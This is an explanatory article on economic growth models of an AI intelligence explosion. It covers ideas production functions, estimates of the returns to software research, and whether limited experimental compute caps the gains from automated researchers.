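# Economic models of the intelligence explosion and whether AI researchers' own views should inform them

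## The self-improvement argument and the economists' tools for testing it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway acceleration in the abilities of AI systems, which would begin once they could do much of the work of improving AI. The idea is almost as old as the field of AI. Since about 2017, a small number of economists have modeled it with the equations they use to study economic growth. In these models, the outcome depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find, how far researchers can make do without extra computing power, and how much of the research AI can do. These quantities could in principle be measured. Most of them concern the daily work of AI laboratories, which raises the question of how much economists should learn from the people who work there.

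The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, often dated to 1966). He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, this machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good had described the mechanism as early as 1959, according to a timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), which also lists Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

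Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premise fixes neither the size of each improvement nor the time it takes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor manages a further 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. The machines keep improving forever, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object more generally that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of something that AI cannot supply.

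### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company owns a fixed number of chips and has an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job. If a human or a machine finds a better algorithm, the company can reach the same performance with less computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two recent examples of such improvements: removing duplicated text from the web pages used to train language models, and better balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from.

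If the new algorithm halves the computing power that an automated researcher uses, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If it makes training cheaper instead, the company can train a more capable system on the old budget, which gives it better researchers but not more of them. Either way, more research gets done each month, so the next improvement arrives sooner and again makes the research staff larger or more capable.

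In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many automated researchers OpenAI could run. They put the company's capacity at around ten trillion tokens a day, where tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives some 20 million researcher-equivalents, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. It also assigns every token to research, leaving none for paying customers, so it is better read as a ceiling on what the chips could support than as a forecast of what a company would choose.

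Feedback of this kind is common in technology. Better chips run better chip-design software, for example, but nobody calls that an explosion. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work the product takes over. As AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one. The researchers also explain that the debate has focused on software because a company can use an improved system for research almost immediately, whereas getting better hardware from factories often takes years. In a *software* intelligence explosion, better algorithms alone would drive progress while the stock of chips stayed the same.

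### Production functions, elasticities and ideas

Economists describe any process that turns inputs into output with a production function, a rule giving the output that a set of inputs can yield:

Y = F(X₁, X₂)

Y might be loaves of bread, with bakers and ovens as the two X's. An elasticity measures how strongly output responds to one input while the others stay fixed:

elasticity of Y with respect to X = (percentage change in Y) ÷ (percentage change in X)

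When Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a. If a is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in the input raises output by about half a percent, and doubling the output takes four times the input. Exponents in growth models are elasticities, and most of the disagreement over an intelligence explosion is about their size.

Growth theory applies the same apparatus to knowledge. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair a fault in earlier models, which implied that a larger research effort should bring faster growth. The record of the industrialised countries did not bear this out. In his version, growth still comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on outside quantities such as the growth of population. The core of that model is an ideas production function, which papers on AI now write, give or take a constant and a change of letters, as

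dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

where

- A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency: the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance;
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, that is, the flow of new discoveries;
- R is research effort;
- λ (lambda), at most one, is the parallelisation penalty: researchers who work at the same time duplicate and obstruct one another, so twice the effort brings less than twice the discoveries when λ is below one;
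- β (beta), above zero, captures diminishing returns: the further technology has advanced, the harder the next proportional gain.

Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A rose 700-fold.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ × A^(−β). If β is positive, growth slows as technology advances with a constant research staff. With the illustrative values β = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, the same staff achieves only 71 percent of the old growth rate once A has doubled. Doubling the staff would multiply the growth rate by 1.62, more than enough to make up the loss. In Jones's economy, the extra researchers had to come from a growing population.

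AI changes where they come from. If automated researchers do all the work, research effort equals the computing power available to run them (K, for inference compute) multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it:

R = K × A

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies this substitution as the step that makes explosive growth possible in a model that Jones built around diminishing returns. Technology now enters the equation twice. Its advance uses up the easier ideas, which slows growth, and increases the number of researchers, which speeds growth up. Which effect is stronger depends on λ and β, and the literature summarises the comparison with their ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to software research.

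The substitution is a serious simplification because it counts researchers in a single unit. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and if he is right, a model of this type can overstate what many cheap, mediocre automated researchers would achieve. Ord sees an error in the opposite direction. He writes that because A measures efficiency, the equations describe a "labour explosion" and leave out any gain in intelligence, which makes them something of a lower bound. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how a single measure of software quality should weigh efficiency against capability.

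### Four terms that are easy to run together

Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for any case in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which contribute more in turn. This includes cases where people still do nearly all the work or where the gains fizzle out. Other writers reserve the term for the stage at which AI has taken over the whole process, and Cunningham and colleagues avoid it as a technical term because usage is inconsistent. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way, since AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them.

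AI will not necessarily take over all of AI research. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single such task can hold up the rest. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between whether AI research can be automated and whether it is. They call it *automatable* once AI systems can match the improvements that human researchers make at the same cost, but companies might still employ people after that because of regulation or slow adoption.

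Full automation in turn does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, which means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. An efficiency that doubles every year is growing fast, but it is not accelerating in this sense because its growth rate is constant. Even in a laboratory with no human staff, each doubling could take longer than the one before if β were high enough that research got harder faster than the supply of automated researchers grew. Good did not address this possibility when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

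The last step, from acceleration to explosion, depends on how an explosion is defined. Cunningham and colleagues use a strict definition, under which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. A toy model that Ord credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how this could happen in theory. AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many have occurred after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The equations would stop fitting before then, and the claim is only that they might fit well for a while. Chan and colleagues use a looser definition, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and they regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary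 for a software-driven explosion of that kind.

It is not sufficient under either definition. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A × log A, whose solution outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. In practice, acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one component of its own software until that component nears its ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency might also accelerate while the abilities that matter to the wider economy do not, if those abilities depend on data that better algorithms cannot replace.

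The developments these terms describe also need not happen in a fixed order. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, so research is never fully automated, but an explosion can still occur if that share shrinks fast enough while efficiency rises.

### How the argument reached economics

Solomonoff's equations date from 1985, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published others around the turn of the century. Ord says this work by computer scientists is still little known. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic literature to two other works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) derived conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson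 (2023) offered an early formal model of how quickly AI itself might advance.

In 2025 the focus narrowed from the whole economy to the AI laboratory. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson assumed that AI had already taken over AI research completely, and used the Jones equation to work out whether progress would then speed up or fade. That assumption keeps the algebra short, but it leaves out the period in which people and AI systems share the work, which is the period we can observe now.

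The 2026 models relax it in different ways. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects AI research to other research fields and to the economy that funds it. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into separate links, each with an elasticity that might be estimated from data. Tadepalli models the speed of automation instead of assuming full automation. He calls the literature "still-too-small", and it comes from a handful of people, several of whom have written papers together.

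### Asking the people who do the research

All of these models need facts about how AI research is done, such as whether a team with twice the staff and the same chips would find twice as much, and how much of a project is spent waiting for experiments to finish. Practitioners, the people who do AI research or engineering, see these things first-hand, but little of what they see becomes public. Cunningham and colleagues report that they could find no data on how much AI companies spend running AI systems for their own research, which is one of the main inputs in their model.

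Yet economists have seldom asked. One prominent academic economist, who says he talks to AI laboratories constantly, told The Economist he was "shocked by how few" of his colleagues had tried to speak with Anthropic or OpenAI, in an article Hindustan Times republished as *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*. This is an anecdote from an unnamed source, but other evidence supports it. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay in Inference Magazine, bases most of its analysis of automated AI research on one podcast interview with two researchers, because its author found so little public material on how leading laboratories work. There are exceptions. Chan and colleagues include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside economists, and Cunningham used to work at OpenAI.

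Asking practitioners could serve three purposes, and they demand different things of the answers.

The least demanding use of practitioners' views is to motivate a model. The essay in Inference Magazine does this. It starts from a belief it calls dominant at the AI laboratories, that automated AI researchers would set off a loop of self-improvement, and then examines what would limit such a loop in practice. This use requires only that the belief be common among people whose decisions matter. The model would be worth building even if the belief were quite wrong, because its purpose is to test the belief.

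Economists could also use practitioners' answers to set a model's parameters. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If the elasticity of progress with respect to computing power is constant over that range, this guess implies a value of about 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues propose collecting such judgements by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. For this use, the answers have to be roughly accurate, but each covers only a narrow matter close to the respondent's own work, and economists derive the broader conclusions from the model's equations.

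The third possibility is to ask practitioners to judge the conclusion itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) did something close to this in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 researchers. Two earlier interview studies that they cite had eight and five participants. A researcher who says that an explosion is likely has in effect estimated λ, β, the effect of limited computing power and the pace of automation, and combined them without writing any of it down. The answer may draw on knowledge that no model contains, or it may equally repeat Good's leap from a machine that can improve its successor to a process that never slows, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

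## Diminishing returns and the condition for acceleration

The simplest calculation uses only two of the quantities that such a researcher combines: λ, the parallelisation penalty, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. It assumes that AI systems already do all AI research and that the company's stock of chips never changes. It therefore ignores tasks that only people can do and any shortage of computing power for experiments. Under these assumptions, whether progress accelerates depends on whether the research staff grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of the research.

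Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, illustrate the condition for acceleration with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes two papers, or two months, after which the chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, and progress keeps slowing. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before. Two researchers finish the three papers in a month and a half, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases,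 but progress speeds up only in the second, because the number of researchers doubles each time while the number of papers needed grows by half instead of tripling.

### From two exponents to one condition

The ideas production function puts the same race into algebra. With automated researchers, R = K × A, and the computing power K is now a constant. The growth rate R^λ × A^(−β) becomes

growth rate of A = (K × A)^λ × A^(−β) = K^λ × A^(λ−β)

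Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this factor is above one and every doubling arrives sooner than the last. If λ is smaller, every doubling takes longer. Progress therefore accelerates only if

r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 in the case that fizzles and 1.7 in the case that explodes. If r is exactly one, efficiency grows at a constant rate. It would be an odd coincidence for this to happen naturally, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might bring it about by putting up barriers whenever progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow.

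The stock of chips, K, enters the formula only as a constant multiplier. Doubling a company's chips therefore speeds up its progress at every level of technology but cannot turn a fizzle into an acceleration. Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a different model that adds a delay between a discovery and its use. Rapid progress is not evidence of a self-amplifying loop, since money and people can also produce it, and a laboratory could cross the threshold some time before anyone noticed an acceleration.

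A high r also does not produce an explosion by itself. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 7 for computer hardware, meaning that each time cumulative research spending doubled, the cost of computing halved about seven times. They think this may be somewhat too high, but even half of it would be far above one. Chips improved for decades at such returns without an explosion because the condition r > 1 applies only once the technology being improved also does the research.

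### Three values of beta

A simple example shows how much depends on small differences. It assumes that λ is 1, meaning researchers never get in each other's way, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. A 1,000-fold gain is ten doublings.

| β | r | First four doublings, in months | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 6.0, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 | 121 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 60 months |
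| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6.0, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | 35 months |

If β is 1.2, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. If β is 0.8, each takes about 13 percent less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 46 months.

The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly. Halving both exponents in the last row, to λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, leaves r at 1.25, but each doubling then takes only 7 percent less time than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 90 months instead of 46.

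The starting speed matters at least as much. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would quickly cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two, because many more researchers would be at work. If the first doubling took one month, even the fizzling process in the top row would reach a 1,000-fold gain in 20 months, well ahead of the accelerating process whose first doubling takes six months. In their example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly 30-fold improvement in a little under a year. They compare this very loosely to the yearly gains of leading AI systems at the time, which came from better hardware and higher spending as well as software.

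### Ceilings and retraining time

In the accelerating case in the table, efficiency is up 1,000-fold after 35 months and a million-fold after about 43, when a doubling takes 11 days. The remaining doublings, infinitely many, all fall within the next three months. A real process would reach some limit before the end of that period, and the practical question is how much it would achieve first.

One such limit is a ceiling on what software can do with a given set of chips. As efficiency nears this ceiling, r must fall, reaching zero at the ceiling because further research no longer helps. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the ceiling to be just above the level of the first fully automated researchers. They argue that humans are presumably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth able to do science. The first systems to automate AI research would also probably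 need far more computation in training than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

Ord is less sure that an explosion would get near the ultimate limits. The best possible neural network might fall well short of the best possible algorithm on the same hardware. Some skills depend on information that nobody has written down, so a very intelligent system could lack the data to learn them. Its own growing complexity might also hold an AI system back. Burtsev derives that if difficulty rises without bound near any such limit while the strength of the feedback stays bounded, the process drops below the threshold before reaching the limit. A new research paradigm could then move the limit and restart the process.

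A second constraint is the time needed to train a new system. In the formula above, a discovery makes every automated researcher more efficient at once, but many discoveries help only after the company has trained a new model, and the main phase of training can occupy large data centres for months. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains can themselves shorten training. Suppose a training run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times more efficient. The company could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. If it could repeat this each time, successive runs would take 60, 20, 7 and 2 days, and all future runs together would take less than three months. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better "scaffolding"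 (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), also need no long training run.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time, his term for the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, could keep shortening indefinitely. If it has any minimum, however short, only a finite number of generations can occur before a given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capabilities cannot become infinite by that date, no matter how large the steps are. He accepts that some loops are very fast, since an AI system can redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but he expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

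This rules out an infinite explosion, which few people believed in, but not a dangerous one. Ord sketches a plausible course in which automation shortens the generation time from human to machine speed, so growth accelerates for a while. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles at a much faster but constant rate, then levels off as the system approaches its ceiling. Burtsev's model gives a similar bound. If feedback turns a small gain into 1.5 times that gain in the next generation, extra research effort cannot push growth above 1.5-fold per development cycle, so faster growth overall requires shorter cycles or stronger feedback.

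### How economists estimate r

Nobody has observed a laboratory with no human researchers, so all estimates of r come from periods in which people did the work. They rest on the assumption that a unit of research effort has the same effect whoever supplies it. If so, the estimate needs only two growth rates. The growth rate of technology stays constant only if the growth of research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty:

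λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A)

Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of R)

An economist can therefore estimate r without knowing λ or β, as long as efficiency has grown at a fairly steady rate. For their roughest estimate, Eth and Davidson use a wide set of computer algorithms, not only those used in AI, whose median efficiency on large problems rose by 28 percent a year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which they advise readers to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

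Researchers connected with Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, made most of the estimates of r for particular fields. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at about 0.83 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson report that Epoch's estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, when effort is measured by the number of people in the field. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, give about 1.3 for computer vision and about 1.9 for language models, the field most relevant to an intelligence explosion. The ranges for these two estimates are wide and include values below one.

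Eth and Davidson's own estimate for AI software is partly a judgement. They start from figures like these and raise them by up to a factor of two because improvements in training multiply with other improvements, such as better fine-tuning and running models faster. They add up to another factor of two because efficiency figures miss new abilities. This gives a range of 1 to 4, which they then lower to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains all came while computing power was growing fast, and a software explosion would not have that growth.

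*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With no parallelisation penalty, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 61 percent as long at the top. Two calibrations from 2026 are also near the threshold, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Tadepalli, who estimates the returns for efficiency separately from those for capability.

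| Source | What it covers | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | |
| Epoch estimates in Eth and Davidson | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| | Data needed for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | |
| | Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | includes values below 1 |
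| | Language models | 1.9 | includes values below 1 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, growing computing power | | 1–4 |
| | AI software, fixed computing power | | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Return to AI research | about 1 | |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The estimates are not fully independent, because several of their authors have worked together and the later ranges draw on the earlier studies.

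### What can go wrong with the estimates

Both growth rates are hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of efficiency growth in the main training phase of language models. Including error bars, they range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. To measure this growth, researchers need to know how much computing power went into each model, which companies often keep secret. They also need a test of ability that stays useful for years, which few tests do. The essay's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

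Suppose research input triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Then r is 0.6 if efficiency doubles each year, 1 if it triples, 2.1 if it grows tenfold and 3.6 if it grows fiftyfold. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone is enough to produce nearly all of Davidson and Houlden's range for r. Tadepalli likewise finds that the rate of efficiency growth accounts for more of the uncertainty in his results than all his other inputs combined.

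Research input is no easier to measure. Companies may disclose how many people they employ but not how many do research, and the average quality of researchers can change as a field grows. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, while counting only staff and computing power at the leading companies misses what those companies learn from universities. The second omission could bias the estimate of r in either direction. For example, if outside research grew more slowly than the companies' own staff, true input grew more slowly than measured input, and the estimate of r is too low.

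A subtler error is to credit algorithms with gains that came from bigger computers. The essay from Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a small training run of 10^15 operations, the transformer reached the same performance with about a sixth of the computing power. At 30 times that scale, it needed about one twenty-sixth. The total gain, extrapolated to the largest runs, exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two innovations: the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. A company could therefore record rising efficiency for years just by building larger data centres, without discovering anything new. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if the effect is real, part of the measured growth in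 A would disappear once the stock of chips stopped growing.

The same essay also argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner, more targeted or machine-written training data, on which leading companies spend billions. Headcounts of AI researchers don't include the effort of producing this data, and automated researchers might not be able to supply all of it.

Evidence from older fields avoids some of these problems, since chess programs and logic solvers have long public records. It is unclear whether that evidence applies to language models. Even the image recognition estimate is imperfect, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge, because it measures the computing power needed to *train* a system, while the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to *run* one. The formula omits the extra capability that more efficient training can produce.

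### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden use a simulation to forecast AI progress given the uncertainty about r. The simulation begins when AI systems take over all AI research, holds computing power fixed, and draws three quantities at random: the immediate jump in research speed, the distance to the ceiling, and r. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. "Years of progress" here means progress at the recent pace, which came from more computing power as well as better software.

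The distance to the ceiling is probably the weakest of the inputs. One author explained in an online discussion that he had interviewed various people for their guesses about how far software might surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the results. He agreed with a critic that the range should be much wider, which would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. Guesses gathered in interviews are therefore already part of this economic model, and they help determine its most extreme results.

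Retraining time also matters most at the fast end of the forecast. If each new generation of AI took at least a month to develop and train, there could be at most twelve generations in a year. To fit three years of progress at the recent pace into that year, each generation would have to deliver three months' worth, which does not sound outlandish. For ten years of progress, each would have to deliver ten months' worth.

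### The sceptics' reading

A sceptic can accept every number in the table and still doubt that an explosion is likely. The field estimates date from a period of fast-growing computing power, and when Eth and Davidson adjust for that, their range for r becomes 0.5 to 2, which has a geometric midpoint of one. The upper half of their original range depends on adjustments that nobody has measured. r must also decline at some point, so a value slightly above one today could fall below one before AI takes over the research. The sceptic may add that a shortage of computing power for experiments would lower returns further, a possibility that Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*.

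Those who expect an explosion can reasonably answer some of these objections. Many estimates of r assume that efficiency triples each year, and they are too low if the true figure is closer to tenfold. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which partly compensates for a fixed stock of chips. Neither side can show that its corrections are larger than the other's. Better measurements of the same kind may not settle the matter, because, as Ord notes, the threshold at r = 1 depends on assuming that λ and β stay constant however far technology advances. Without that assumption, returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, and close to the threshold even small errors reverse the prediction.

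The believers' case for a burst of very fast progress is stronger than their case for an explosion, because a burst does not require r to exceed one. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration, would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year. The case for a burst depends on how much a sudden abundance of automated researchers would speed up research at the start, and historical estimates of r provide little evidence about that. Staff and computing power at the leading companies have both grown roughly threefold a year, so past data cannot be used to tell how much progress either would have produced alone. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest one in which a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though they concede that it would be expensive.

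## Experiments, computing power and the limits on extra researchers

An automated researcher with a promising idea still has to test it. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month, 1,000 people are enough to keep the chips in full use, and one experiment in ten leads to an improvement. A million automated researchers would have far more ideas, but the chips would still run only 1,000 experiments a month. The extra researchers could help by weeding out bad ideas before testing. If they did this perfectly, every experiment would succeed and the company would make ten times as many improvements, but adding more researchers beyond that point would not raise the number further.

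The condition r > 1 ignores the need to test ideas because it equates research effort with the number of automated researchers.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. Inference Magazine guesses, very roughly, that an AI company uses about 60 percent of its computing power to serve customers and only about 10 percent for experiments. Copies of an automated researcher would take chips away from those experiments, so the magazine concludes that a company should run none until the copies' ideas are better than those of its best people. That is too strict, because an automated researcher that catches a bug before a large experiment starts may save more computing power than it uses. Still, a model that holds experimental compute constant while labour multiplies leaves out a real trade-off.

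### A formula for two inputs

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For research effort R, produced from labour L and experimental compute E, it is

R = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma), between zero and one, is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is zero, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so an extra researcher without extra experiments adds nothing. If σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the total. If σ is above one, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other. At exactly one, the formula becomes R = E^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

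Suppose the two weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and automation multiplies labour by 900 while the chips stay the same. Then

- at σ = 0.5, R = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/900) ≈ 2
- at σ = 1, R = √900 = 30
- at σ = 2, R = (½ + ½ × √900)² ≈ 240

The same automated workforce on the same chips could therefore double research effort or raise it 240-fold, depending on a single parameter. Values just below 1 are especially hard to interpret, because they imply a ceiling that may be very high.

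| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 240 | no ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips in each case. If σ is above one, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly one, r times labour's weight, 1 − γ, has to exceed one. If σ is below one, research effort can't rise past its ceiling, so growth keeps accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances. In that case, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

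Even in the middle case, the threshold is hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend 59 to 75 percent of their research money on compute rather than researchers. In a competitive market, that share equals γ. If γ is about two thirds, only about a third of r counts, so all of their own estimates of r fall below the threshold.

Even with a low σ, progress could be fast for a while. With a ceiling of 32, research effort could rise up to 32-fold before compute stopped the increase, and progress would slow only later, as ideas became harder to find.

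The formula also ignores time. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current level of software limits how much new research can add at once. His equation handles this problem better but is harder to estimate.

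### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They could not observe a company whose labour had grown 900-fold, so they looked at how companies respond to prices. A company that minimises its costs chooses its inputs so that

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the cost of a researcher and p is the price of a unit of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers and the company responds by using 100 times as much per researcher, σ is 2. If it uses only about three times as much, σ is 0.5.

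They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Only DeepMind's data cover the whole period. Staff numbers came from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from financial statements where they could and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They used chip rental rates as the price of compute. Their only source on research compute was a press report that OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024 was a third of its training spending, and they applied that fraction to every company in every year.

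With raw compute as the second input, they estimate σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, and with equal weights on labour and compute, 900 times the labour would raise research effort about 300-fold.

Their second specification assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. A test that was informative for GPT-2 may be worthless for a model trained with thousands of times more compute. They therefore replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. This number is the company's research compute divided by its training compute, multiplied by a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour without extra experiments achieves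 nothing.

An invented example shows how the same facts can support both results. Suppose that over some years wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and both the largest training run and companies' research compute per employee grow 1,000-fold. Compute has become 20 times cheaper relative to labour, so the 1,000-fold rise in its use per employee implies a σ of about 2.3. But a frontier experiment now uses 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much as before, or 50 times as much relative to wages. Companies still run as many of these experiments per employee, which implies a σ of zero, because they evidently could not replace experiments with people.

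Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

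They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The contrast between the two columns survives every check, but the 0.89 estimate is below the threshold of 1, while the rest of its column is above it. Pricing chips differently is enough to change the result from substitutes to weak complements.

The second column has a more serious weakness, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They set research compute at a third of training compute, so their number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The estimate of zero comes largely from that assumption. The true fraction would not matter as long as it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. In support of this specification, Whitfill and Wu note that adding training compute to the regression should have made no difference if raw compute were the right input. That is weak evidence, since they calculated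 research compute from training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute. That seems right, because the study narrowed the dispute to a question about how AI research works that its data could not answer.

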